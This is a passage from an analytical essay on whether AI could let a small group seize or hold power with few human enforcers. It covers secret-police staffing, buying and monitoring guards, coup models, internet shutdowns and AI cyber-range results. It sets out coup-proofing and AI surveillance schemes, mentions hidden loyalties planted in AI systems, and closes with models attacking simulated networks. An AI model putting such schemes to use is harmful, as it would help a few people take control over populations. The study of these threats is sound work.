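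Above all, the calculation assumes that no crowd forms. Arresting organisers doesn't help much when a whole country shares a grievance and people protest without being organised. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an article from the Norwegian peace research institute PRIO, notes that China's 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country despite extensive censorship and surveillance. Protesters also change their methods. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) describes people hiding their identities and splitting into smaller groups instead of giving up. If crowds appeared in 200 cities, as they did in Iran in January 2026, a force of 200 would have one officer for each city.

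For a country of 10 million, a few thousand people is therefore a more realistic minimum than 200, and even that applies only while prevention works. It is still far fewer than the roughly 110,000 the country would have if it matched Iran's Guards and Basij, which have one member for every 90 people.

### What secret police have needed

Political police forces have varied enormously in size, and the smallest of them relied on a great many helpers.

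The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's political police, had far fewer officers than its reputation suggests. In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), the historian Robert Gellately reported that the Düsseldorf district had 281 in 1937 for about four million people. They managed partly because the public supplied much of their information. In the Würzburg files on forbidden contact with Jews, Gellately found that more than half of the cases began with a denunciation. The historian Eric Johnson later argued that denunciations mattered less in cases against Communists and other groups that the Gestapo pursued on its own initiative. The 281 officers were also only one part of a much larger system, since the Gestapo could call on the ordinary police, the Nazi party's neighbourhood wardens and the concentration camps.

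East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was much larger relative to its population. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one staff member or informer for every 59 inhabitants. In June of that year the Stasi counted about 2,500 active opponents in some 160 groups, with a hard core of about 60. It already had the kind of list that AI is supposed to provide, and it employed about 36 full-time staff for each person on that list.

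The government fell despite having the list. The leadership held back from arresting everyone on it, partly because the country depended on West German credit. On 9 October about 70,000 people, most of whom had never belonged to an opposition group, marched through Leipzig. Some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen standing by let them pass. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. This is probably the best historical evidence against the small-force view, because the Stasi had solved the information problem about as well as anyone could without relying mainly on computers. It is weaker evidence about a ruler who would have arrested all 2,500 in June.

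Xinjiang, in north-western China, is the clearest case of a government combining AI surveillance with mass recruitment. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 security posts advertised in the year from August 2016, in a region of about 24 million people. Most were for auxiliary police, many of them in new neighbourhood police stations. During the same period the authorities were using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the platform with five other systems. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the government called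 education and training, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

The recruitment in Xinjiang does not show that AI-guided targeted repression needs a large force, because the authorities there were trying to control and change a whole population, which is a much bigger task than finding 1,000 organisers. It does show that a government can escape the calibration dilemma by setting the threshold very low, if it doesn't mind imprisoning many harmless people and can recruit enough staff to deal with everyone the system flags.

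In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that surveillance in China as a whole depends more on organisation and labour than on advanced technology. Pei estimates the police units that handle political threats have only 60,000 to 100,000 officers, about as many per resident as the Gestapo had in Düsseldorf. But they can draw on the ordinary police, party branches, universities and employers, and on informers, who may number more than ten million, or about 1% of the population. The Communist Party built much of this network before it had facial recognition. Pei thinks spreading the work also protects the party's leaders, because no single agency becomes powerful enough to threaten them.

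The table below converts each ratio to a country of 10 million, so that it can be compared with the calculation above.

| Force | Inhabitants per member | Equivalent for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Gestapo, Düsseldorf district, 1937 | About 14,000 | About 700 |
| China's political police, Pei's estimate | 14,000 to 23,500 | About 430 to 710 |
| Xinjiang, posts advertised in one year | About 265 | About 37,500 |
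| Stasi full-time staff, 1989 | About 180 | About 55,500 |
| Stasi staff and informers, 1989 | About 59 | About 170,000 |

A political police force of several hundred for 10 million people therefore has precedents. But no government seems to have run one without far more people to supply information and to control the streets and prisons.

### Whether surveillance has replaced enforcers

So far, surveillance seems to have changed what enforcers do more than it has reduced their number. Guo (2024) did fieldwork in Shaanxi province in 2023 for *Under Watchful Eyes* and found local governments still recruiting many human watchers. The watchers patrol neighbourhoods, visit people the government considers risky, record who moves in and out, and try to settle complaints. Many neighbourhoods score them out of ten each month, deducting one point for a missed visit and two to five for letting a complaint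 grow into a protest. In Guo's statistical analysis, complaints were less likely to escalate in places with more watchers, while having more cameras made no such difference. Unlike cameras, watchers know the residents and can promise help as well as threaten.

These watchers are not formal government employees, so the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found could partly reflect a shift towards cheaper staff. The Population Studies and Training Center (2026), a research centre at Brown University, likewise describes workers who monitor households for city governments and whose own phones now track them. The Chinese Communist Party also hires companies to watch public opinion online, according to *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, a July 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy.

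Censorship is the clearest case of machines taking over work from people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that human reviewers once did most of this work in China, but could not keep up as the number of internet users passed one billion. Large platforms now use AI to scan text, images and video, and can block a post before anyone sees it. This work needs no physical presence, and people would never have done most of it by hand at that scale.

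Most of the evidence predates language models that can follow a conversation and investigate a question. The Stasi's informers mainly listened, remembered and reported, and today's AI can do much of that for anything people write or say near a compromised phone. Sania and colleagues argue that AI greatly reduces the labour that mass surveillance needs. If so, a ruler might need a political police force only as large as the Gestapo, even if people didn't inform on each other. No government has shown this yet, and a person would still have to do much of what Guo's watchers do.

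Surveillance-guided repression also suits established governments much better than it suits new rulers. An established government can build files on its population over many years and start arresting people while the country is calm, so a five-year delay in robots might make little difference to its hold on power. A group that has just seized power may face crowds within hours, and an AI company's chief executive has no police powers. Both would need enough enforcers to get through the first weeks before surveillance could reduce the number required.

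Lian returned to the problem in October 2026 with *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, in the Journal of Democracy. According to the article's summary, "seeing is not enforcing" and a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. A ruler with 200 officers and a secret list of targets would be in trouble if even one officer leaked the list the night before they acted.

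## Buying and watching a loyal human force

Rulers who fear betrayal have long paid their guards well and spied on them. AI might improve both methods. It could make a small group rich enough to pay its guards far more than soldiers usually earn, and it could read everything those guards write. If money and monitoring made people almost as dependable as machines, a ruler would not have to wait for robots.

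### Paying fewer people more

Selectorate theory is the best-known account of how leaders buy support. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship, the selectorate might be the officer corps or the members of the ruling party, and the winning coalition might be a handful of them.

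Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public service worth $20 to each person in the country. With a coalition of 10, the leader can offer each supporter $100 in cash, which they would much prefer to the service. With a coalition of 100, the cash comes to only $10 each, and the supporters would rather have the service. The fewer supporters a leader needs, the more the leader can pay each one and the less the leader has to do for anyone else.

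A challenger can promise to reward supporters who change sides but, once in power, is free to choose a different coalition. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, divided by S, the number of people who could fill those places. If the ruler needs 10 supporters and could draw them from 1,000 people, that chance is 1%. If only 20 people are suitable, it is 50%. Supporters who are easy to replace are therefore more loyal, and the ruler can pay them less.

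AI would shrink W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, but its effect on the ratio of W to the pool they are drawn from depends on which people the ruler still needs. Guards who follow instructions from an AI system might need little training, so the ruler could replace them from a large pool. The few engineers who understand that system would be much harder to replace, and so less loyal.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* treats all supporters as equally important, but in a palace guard the commander matters far more than an ordinary guard. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of later work on the theory, argues that the theory's two main concepts, both groups of people, are hard to apply to dictatorships with no real rules for replacing a leader. It also finds flaws in how these groups are measured, which weakens the statistical evidence that coalition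 size affects how long rulers last.

### When the guards could take over

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that it is less severe than it looks, because a general who takes over also inherits the ruler's enemies.

In their model, a general with a force of strength s decides whether to attempt a coup. The ruler's own defences have strength 1, and an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion, has strength T. The general defeats the ruler with probability s/(s + 1) and the outside threat with probability s/(s + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general and serving the ruler is worth b. A coup costs c, whether or not it succeeds. The general attempts one if:

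s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c > b × s/(s + T)

The table uses illustrative numbers. In the first row, s is 4, T is 1, b is 0.25 and c is 0.3. Each later row changes one of them.

| Situation | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | The general's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.34 | 0.20 | Coup |
| Stronger outside threat (T = 4) | 0.10 | 0.125 | Loyalty |
| Better rewards for serving (b = 0.5) | 0.34 | 0.40 | Loyalty |
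| Costlier coup (c = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.20 | Loyalty |
| Weaker force (s = 1) | −0.05 | 0.125 | Loyalty |

High pay keeps the general loyal through b, and monitoring could do so through c. Weakening the force also keeps the general loyal, but it lowers the chance of defeating the outside threat from 80% to 50%.

As long as the ruler knows how serious the threat is, some combination of these measures will always prevent a coup. The danger arises when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat builds a powerful army, and a general who can see that the threat is small is free to use that army against the ruler. AI could reduce this danger by giving the ruler an intelligence assessment that did not come from the general.

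If the model is right, a ruler could also be in danger after AI helped to defeat every foreign rival and domestic movement, because the guards would no longer need to fear what came after a coup. The ruler could then shrink the force, if the guards allowed it. McMahon and Slantchev leave out how a general persuades other officers to join, which is the part of a coup that Singh thinks matters most.

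### The price of 20,000 guards

Paying 20,000 guards $500,000 each would cost $10 billion a year. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

But OpenAI was still far from profitable, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Forlini cites a forecast that it will use up $45 billion in cash this year and a source who put the money on its balance sheet at $130 billion. If all of that were cash and the losses continued at the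 same rate, it would last almost three years. Paying the guards as well would cut that to a little over two years. The chief executive would also have to explain the extra $10 billion to the board and the auditors.

A force of 20,000 guards would also be too small for some countries. The earlier force-size calculation suggested that a country of 10 million needs a few thousand guards, so 20,000 might be enough for a country of about 50 million. At 4,000 guards for every 10 million people, the United States would need about 136,000. At the same cost per guard, they would cost $68 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's revenue.

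A head of state would find the money much more easily, since $10 billion is about 1% of what the United States spends on defence. Income from AI might one day let governments do without taxpayers, but the rulers of rich countries can already afford a well-paid guard force, so a lack of money is probably not what stops them.

Whether $500,000 is enough depends on what the guards could gain by turning on the ruler. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, calculate the lowest wage that keeps soldiers from attempting a coup, which they call an efficiency wage:

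w = β × [γ × M + (1 − γ) × A]

Here γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, M is what each soldier would earn if the army ruled, and A is what each would receive as an ordinary citizen after a failed coup. β is slightly less than 1 because the gains from a coup come later.

Because of M, a ruler may not save money by keeping a small force. Soldiers who seized power would divide the country's income among themselves, so a smaller force means a larger share for each. Suppose the guards could capture $50 billion a year and had a 20% chance of success. Leaving out β and A, 20,000 guards would need $500,000 each, while 2,000 guards would need $5 million each. The total is $10 billion in both cases. Selectorate theory is right that a ruler can pay a smaller group more per person, but the ruler may also have to pay them more to keep them loyal.

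Loyalty could be cheaper to buy than it is in an oil state, because AI wealth may be harder to seize. Soldiers who capture an oilfield can sell the oil, but those who capture a data centre still need engineers, customers and a supply of chips, and the AI might refuse to work for them. A small cadre would also be less likely to succeed if other forces could oppose it. And a ruler who executed failed plotters would make A much worse than it is in the model, where they return to ordinary work.

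Recruiting people is also slower than buying computing power. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will make it much easier to turn money into labour. Today even a billionaire struggles to find people able and willing to do a particular job, and organisations become less efficient as they grow. AI systems can be copied. Anyone building a human guard force would still face all the old difficulties, including having to ask thousands of strangers whether they would help hold down a country.

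### What money has bought

Oil provides the best evidence on bought loyalty, because it gives rulers a large income that they don't have to collect from taxpayers. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) compared each dictatorship's years of higher oil income with its years of lower oil income. More oil income increased military spending and lowered the risk that a rival group would overthrow the regime and set up a new dictatorship. Their Good Authority article *How oil helps dictatorships survive* (2014) explains that oil makes it easier to buy the military's support but has little effect on whether a country becomes a democracy. This suggests that money protects rulers better against other members of the elite than against a popular movement.

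Oil income might rise or fall for political reasons, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The timing of oil and gas discoveries is closer to chance. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) found that large discoveries reduced a dictator's risk of losing power by 30% to 50% and more than doubled the dictator's remaining time in office.

These are averages, and they don't show how much of the effect came from paying soldiers. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that oil also gives people more reason to seize power, and cite Nigeria, where the military took over again in 1983 after an oil boom. Good Authority's article used oil-rich Gabon as an example of stability, but in August 2023 the commander of Gabon's Republican Guard, the force that protected the president, overthrew him.

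Some Gulf monarchies use their wealth to hire foreign police and soldiers. Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a mostly Shia population, and it has recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities in Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria. In 2011 its forces crushed a mass uprising with Saudi and Emirati support, and hardly any of their members changed sides. Foreign recruits are less likely to have relatives in the crowd, and they may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. They are also easy to replace, so selectorate theory would predict their loyalty. But foreign soldiers have sometimes overthrown the rulers they served. The Mamluks, whom Egypt's sultans had bought abroad as slaves, took power in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years.

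Bashar al-Assad's army collapsed in 2024 partly because he paid his soldiers badly. Many earned no more than a few tens of dollars a month, and some lived off bribes at checkpoints. Russia and Iran had also stopped giving him enough help. When rebels attacked in late November, whole units abandoned their positions. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but it was almost worthless because few soldiers expected him to be there to pay it. By 8 December he had fled and the rebels were in Damascus.

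Good pay did not prevent the mutiny by Wagner, a Russian private military company run by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its fighters earned several times the average Russian wage, and President Putin later said that the state had spent about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, on their pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023. That June the defence ministry ordered them to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control. He seized the military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. His fighters shot down several aircraft before he called off the mutiny. They had followed the man who hired them even though the state funded their pay. A ruler could reduce this danger by paying every guard directly, which software makes easy. It would be harder to stop guards from trusting a commander they see every day more than a distant paymaster.

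### Watching the watchers

Dictators have always spied on the people who protect them. *Double-Edged Swords* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) explains that internal security services devote much of their effort to watching senior and middle-ranking members of the regime because coups are the most common way for dictators to fall. AI could extend this surveillance to everyone in the force.

The simplest way for a ruler to watch guards is to read their messages. If 20,000 guards each send 50 messages a day, they produce a million. At 500 messages an hour, reading them all would take 250 people working eight-hour days, any of whom might sympathise with a plot. A language model could read every message and follow up on the worrying ones. It could detect that an officer has started to complain about a commander, fallen into debt or begun to use odd phrases with one friend.

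A second system could use phone records and locations to map the guards' contacts. A coup usually requires people in different units to cooperate, so the software could look for new links between units. Two commanders who have no work in common but keep switching off their phones at the same time would stand out, even if they never wrote anything suspicious.

The ruler could also divide the force so that no unit can act alone. One unit might have the vehicles, another the ammunition and a third the communications equipment. AI could plan duties and transfers and keep friends apart, which would otherwise take a large staff. An operation would then need a central order to bring the units together.

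Monitoring could be most effective against the coordination that Singh describes. If an AI system regularly sent guards fake invitations to join a plot and punished those who failed to report them, a guard who received a real invitation would assume it was another test. If plotters seized a television station and announced that the army had joined them, the ruler could immediately show every unit that the others were still in their barracks.

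False alarms are also easier to manage among guards than across a whole population. If 20 of the 20,000 guards are plotting, a 99% accurate system would flag nearly all of them, along with about 200 innocent guards. The ruler could move all 220 to harmless jobs without imprisoning anyone. However, the innocent guards might resent being moved, and repeated screening would produce new false alarms.

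People who will refuse an order are much harder to detect than people plotting a coup. A coup requires planning, but soldiers can decide not to shoot when they see the crowd, without discussing it beforehand. They may not know themselves what they will do. Monitoring messages would probably have done little to help Sheikh Hasina in August 2024 if the troops only decided when the order came.

There is little public evidence about how well AI can judge soldiers' loyalty. In 2022, a research institute in Hefei, China, announced software that it claimed could measure Communist Party members' loyalty from their facial expressions and brain waves as they studied party doctrine. The institute soon deleted the announcement. The episode suggests that some officials are interested, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the method works.

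### Older precautions and their cost in battle

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for measures that protect rulers against coups. McMahon and Slantchev's examples include making units communicate through central channels, dispersing them and staffing them with people from other regions. Geddes and colleagues add paramilitary forces that balance the army, promotions for loyal officers and purges of suspect ones. They note that interfering with promotions is safer once a loyal paramilitary force is in place, since angry officers may otherwise stage a coup.

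Many of these measures make an army worse at fighting. Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls during the Iran–Iraq war because Iraq's survival was at stake, while Muammar Gaddafi, who faced milder threats, deliberately kept Libya's army weak for most of his rule. AI could reduce some of the costs:

| Older precaution | Cost in battle | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Communication only through central channels | Neighbouring units cannot help each other quickly | Units could talk freely while software listened |
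| Scattered units and frequent transfers | Soldiers fight beside people they barely know | Good monitoring might make this less necessary |
| Command reserved for relatives or members of one sect | Some of the best officers never get to lead | A ruler could appoint able outsiders and watch them |
| A separate force to guard against the army | Two forces compete for weapons and may not cooperate | The second force could be smaller |

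McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers gain anything by choosing incompetent officers. In their model, a ruler does better by appointing the most competent general from a privileged group and limiting the size of the army, because a bad general wastes expensive weapons.

Fighting quality matters less for a cadre that mainly arrests unarmed people. It would matter a great deal if a foreign army invaded, or if crowds appeared in many cities at once and scattered units had to work together. Even with excellent monitoring, a ruler would still need the second force, because software can detect that the commander of the guard is planning a coup, but somebody loyal has to arrest him.

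### Rivals, administrators and replacements

A rival can often bribe guards for much less than the ruler spends to keep them loyal. The ruler pays 20,000 guards every year. A foreign government or a rival company might need only 100 of them, in the right positions, and could offer each $10 million, for a total of $1 billion, or a tenth of the annual payroll. Under selectorate theory, guards have reason to distrust a rival's promises, but not to refuse cash in advance. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials said they had paid some senior Iraqi officers not to fight. Monitoring would make such deals riskier, though a rival with equally good AI could help the guards hide them.

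The people who run the monitoring system could be even more dangerous. They could delete warnings about their friends or invent evidence against their enemies. In 1979 the director of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. AI would reduce the number of people with access to the monitoring system, perhaps to a few dozen administrators, whom a ruler could pay extremely well. But they would be hard to replace, and in selectorate theory supporters who are harder to replace are less loyal.

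The company that built the system could betray the ruler too. The secret loyalties Forethought describes would work as well in monitoring software as in weapons, and a president who bought the software might be handing control of the guard force to the company's chief executive. Forethought recommends that democratic governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company can use it for a coup. A dictator could do the same and have two systems check each other, although each would need its own administrators.

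The prospect of robots also makes loyalty harder to buy, even before they arrive. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a new democracy struggles to control the army it inherits, because soldiers know that it will disband them as soon as it can. They can't rely on promises of future pay, so the government has to pay them more now, and sometimes it can't pay enough. Guards who expect robots to replace them would be in the same position. McMahon and Slantchev object that a government can't disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup gives it reason to keep paying. That may protect the guards at first, but each delivery of robots would reduce the damage the guards could do, and they might attempt a coup while they still could.

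Suppose a guard earns $400,000 a year more than any other job would pay, until robots replace him. If robots are 20 years away, staying loyal is worth up to $8 million in extra pay. If they are two years away, it is worth at most $800,000, and a rival could beat that with a $1 million bribe. The ruler could pay more of the money in advance, but guards who already had it would have less reason to stay loyal. A five-year delay in robots might therefore make human guards more dependable in the meantime.

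## Cutting off power, water and communications

If remote coercion worked well enough, a ruler might not need to send guards to confront opponents. A modern city gets its electricity, water and phone service through a small number of control rooms, and the engineers in one of them can cut off a million people. Residents who could hide from a patrol would still lose service. On this view, a ruler who controlled these systems could govern with very few police, and robots would add little.

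Whether that is right depends on what the ruler wants the cut to achieve. The purpose may be to punish a population until it gives in, or to stop opponents from coordinating, usually by cutting communications. Plotters might also use a cut to disable the state's defenders for the few hours it takes to seize power. Unlike punishment, a cut that keeps a garrison from receiving its orders works even if nobody changes their mind.

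### Do shutdowns stop protests?

Governments often shut down the internet during unrest, so communications cuts are the best-studied form of remote coercion. In these studies, shutdowns work less well for governments than one might expect.

On 28 January 2011, three days into the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones. The cut seems to have spread the protests across Cairo, according to a difference-in-differences analysis by the political scientist Navid Hassanpour in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014). Until then, protesters had concentrated on Tahrir Square in the city center, but now they also appeared in many other parts of the city. The police withdrew from the streets that night, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

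Hassanpour's explanation is a threshold model, in which people join a protest once a large enough share of those they hear from are joining. Suppose a man in Cairo will join if at least a third of the people he hears from do. Online he hears from 30 people, of whom five are protesting, so he stays at home. When the network is cut, he hears only from six neighbours, and if three of them are protesting, he joins them. In streets where nobody is protesting, the cut keeps people at home. But it also frees small groups from the influence of a cautious majority, and the police then have to deal with many crowds instead of one.

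Egypt is a single case, and organisers had already called mass demonstrations for that Friday. The protests would probably have grown without the cut, though perhaps in fewer places.

Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) covers many more events. Officials in India shut down the internet more often than those in almost any other country, usually in one district or state at a time. Rydzak examined how daily protest in 2016 changed during these shutdowns. Violent protest increased, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak thinks this is because a riot takes far less coordination than a peaceful march. Officials may also order shutdowns where they expect violence, in which case the shutdowns did not cause all of the increase.

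Anita Gohdes found in *Pulling the Plug* (2015) that the Syrian government killed significantly more people on days with nationwide internet outages than on other days, which suggests that it timed the outages to accompany its offensives. Gohdes used the records of several groups that documented the war. Since an outage also makes deaths harder to report, Gohdes used the overlap between the groups' lists to estimate how many deaths all of them had missed.

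At other times the Syrian government had good reason to leave the network on. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) used software to classify recorded killings as targeted at particular people or indiscriminate. A larger share of the state's violence was targeted where internet access was better.

Shutting down the network makes surveillance-guided repression harder, because the ruler loses most of the data that AI would use to find organisers. The ruler may then need enough enforcers to face whole crowds, instead of the few who could have arrested the organisers earlier.

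### Iran's blackout and whitelist

Iran's government cut communications on a far larger scale in January 2026. At first it interfered only locally. From 29 December 2025, connections slowed or failed in the districts where people were protesting, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). Phones often seemed to be connected, but apps would not load.

On 8 January 2026, Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered the state company that runs the main international gateway to cut off the whole country. This took a little over two hours. By 10:15 that evening, connectivity was below 1% of its usual level, according to *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), a report by the digital rights group Filterwatch. The authorities also shut down mobile phones, landlines and the National Information Network, the domestic internet they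 had spent over a decade building. The domestic shutdown must have been incomplete or brief, because the report describes hundreds of thousands of people exchanging messages over domestic infrastructure during the blackout.

Aceto and colleagues found that most Iranian internet addresses remained visible to the outside world, so the authorities were mainly filtering traffic at the border rather than dismantling the connections. That made it easier to let selected traffic through later.

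Some Iranians had terminals for Starlink, a satellite service that bypasses the national network. According to *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026), the government reportedly jammed the signal with military-grade mobile equipment and searched for dishes on homes in Tehran. The jamming only partly worked, and Starlink terminals still connected thousands of people.

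From mid-January the authorities moved to a whitelist, which means that they blocked everything by default and then approved particular services and users.

| Date in 2026 | Communications in Iran |
|---|---|
| 8 January | Near-total cut, including phones and the domestic network |
| 15–18 January | Text messages return, followed by domestic banking and ride-hailing apps, then Google Search |
| 27 January | Wider access returns, but many foreign platforms stay blocked |
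| 28 February | Second near-total cut, as American and Israeli air strikes begin |
| 26 May | Partial restoration after 88 days |

Internet access depended on a person's standing with the state. Officials and loyalists had "white SIM cards" with unrestricted access, and news agencies close to the security forces kept posting on Telegram and X while the public was offline. Merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce could get online if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge about how they would use the connection.

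The second cut reduced connectivity to about 4% of its usual level, and then to about 1% within a day. It lasted 2,093 hours, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, cited in Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026). During the cut, the National Security Council approved "Internet Pro", a paid service for technology companies, vetted merchants and other favoured groups, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported that in June connections were still very slow and many platforms remained restricted.

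It is hard to tell how much the January blackout helped to end the protests, because it began on the evening when the killing escalated. *Together, we can release Iran's chokehold*, an appeal by the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, explains that protesters could no longer warn each other of danger or call for medical help, and that witnesses could not send out evidence. But people were still protesting on 9 and 10 January, while the network was down, so the blackout alone did not stop them.

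The blackout may also have helped the government by isolating its own forces from one another. If an officer in Kermanshah had refused to fire, soldiers elsewhere would have had little chance of hearing about it, and in Singh's theory soldiers desert when they expect others to. Nobody seems to have direct evidence of this.

A small number of engineers could cut off communications across Iran, but the government still relied on the Guards and the Basij to control the streets. In March, when connectivity had been at about 1% for eleven days, The Jerusalem Post quoted the police chief, Ahmadreza Radan, warning that his forces would treat protesters as enemies and had "their hands on the trigger".

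### Punishing a population

A ruler who threatens to leave a city without power until it obeys is practising compellence. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, because people have to do something they were refusing to do, and everyone can see them give way.

Most of the evidence comes from wars. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined strategic bombing campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. Campaigns that aimed to make civilians suffer, including by destroying their electricity and fuel supplies, almost never forced a government to give in. Bombing was more effective when it convinced a government that its armed forces could no longer achieve their aims. Pape argues that modern states can withstand great hardship and that civilians under attack tend to get angry at the attacker. His cases may make threats look less effective than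 they are, because they leave out governments that gave in before they were bombed.

Since October 2022 Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones. By the summer of 2024 Ukraine had lost more than half of its pre-war generating capacity, and many cities had electricity for only part of the day. Repair crews kept restoring power, often at great risk, and Ukraine kept fighting. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians willing to give up some territory for peace rose from about 10% in 2022 to 38% at the end of 2024. But defeats at the front and doubts about Western support could explain the change at least as well as the blackouts.

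Cyberattacks have an even worse record of coercion. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness counted 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Only 11, or about 6%, produced a concession, and governments often combined those 11 with other pressure, so the cyber operation may not have been what worked.

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested whether hacking affects fighting on the battlefield. They compared the timing of about 1,800 cyberattacks by both sides in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016 with that of about 26,000 reported acts of violence. If the attacks had coerced anyone, the fighting should have changed afterward, but they had little or no effect on it. The hackers also struggled to respond to events at the front. Most of the attacks were fairly minor, so the result is weaker evidence about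 a long power cut.

Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. Staff drove to the substations and operated the equipment by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

A domestic ruler has some advantages over a foreign attacker. An unarmed city can't defend itself, and the ruler may only want its people to go home, which is a much smaller demand than surrender. Ethiopia's government came close to testing whether cutting off services is enough in Tigray, a northern region of several million people. From November 2020 it cut off electricity, phones and banking there for most of a two-year war, and blocked much of the food and medicine. Tigray's leaders agreed to disarm only in November 2022, after a huge offensive by Ethiopian and Eritrean troops. Hunger and isolation must have weakened them, but the government did not rely on these alone. Tigray had an army,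 though, and a city without one might give in sooner.

### Disabling defenders during a seizure of power

Plotters need a cut to last only a few hours, so disabling defenders looks much more promising than punishing a population.

The closest recent example is the American raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. Electricity failed in parts of the city as special forces flew in to capture President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that Cyber Command had helped clear the way. The New York Times later reported, citing unnamed officials, that a cyberattack had cut the power. Most residents lost power for only minutes, but some areas near the military base where Maduro was staying had none for up to 36 hours. Venezuelan officials reported physical damage to substations, so hacking may not have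 been the only cause. Neither government seems to have published a technical account that establishes the cause.

Either way, soldiers captured Maduro. More than 150 aircraft took part, and roughly 200 troops went in on the ground and fought his guards. The darkness probably made their work safer. The raid did not give the United States direct control of the Venezuelan state, because Maduro's vice-president took over with much of the same government. Most domestic plotters also could not copy the raid, since it was an attack by the world's strongest military on a far weaker one.

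Russia gained less from a similar effort in February 2022. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used. The Ukrainians found other ways to communicate, and the assault on Kyiv failed.

In a coup, cutting communications could stop loyal commanders from contacting one another just after the plotters had announced that the army was on their side. If Turkey's plotters had shut down the mobile network in 2016, Erdogan could not have reached the nation through an iPhone. But a complete blackout would also block the plotters' own announcement and, if Hassanpour is right, might bring out crowds where the plotters had not planned for them. Plotters would therefore prefer to control who can communicate, as Iran's government did with its whitelist. They would still need people to occupy the buildings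 and arrest the president, but a few battalions might be enough, so a five-year delay in robots would make little difference to the plotters.

### What AI adds

Attacks on well-defended networks used to need skilled teams working for months, and every member of the team could leak the plan. AI may now be able to do much of this work.

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best performer in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in three of ten attempts. The institute and a security firm then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It had stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

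| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

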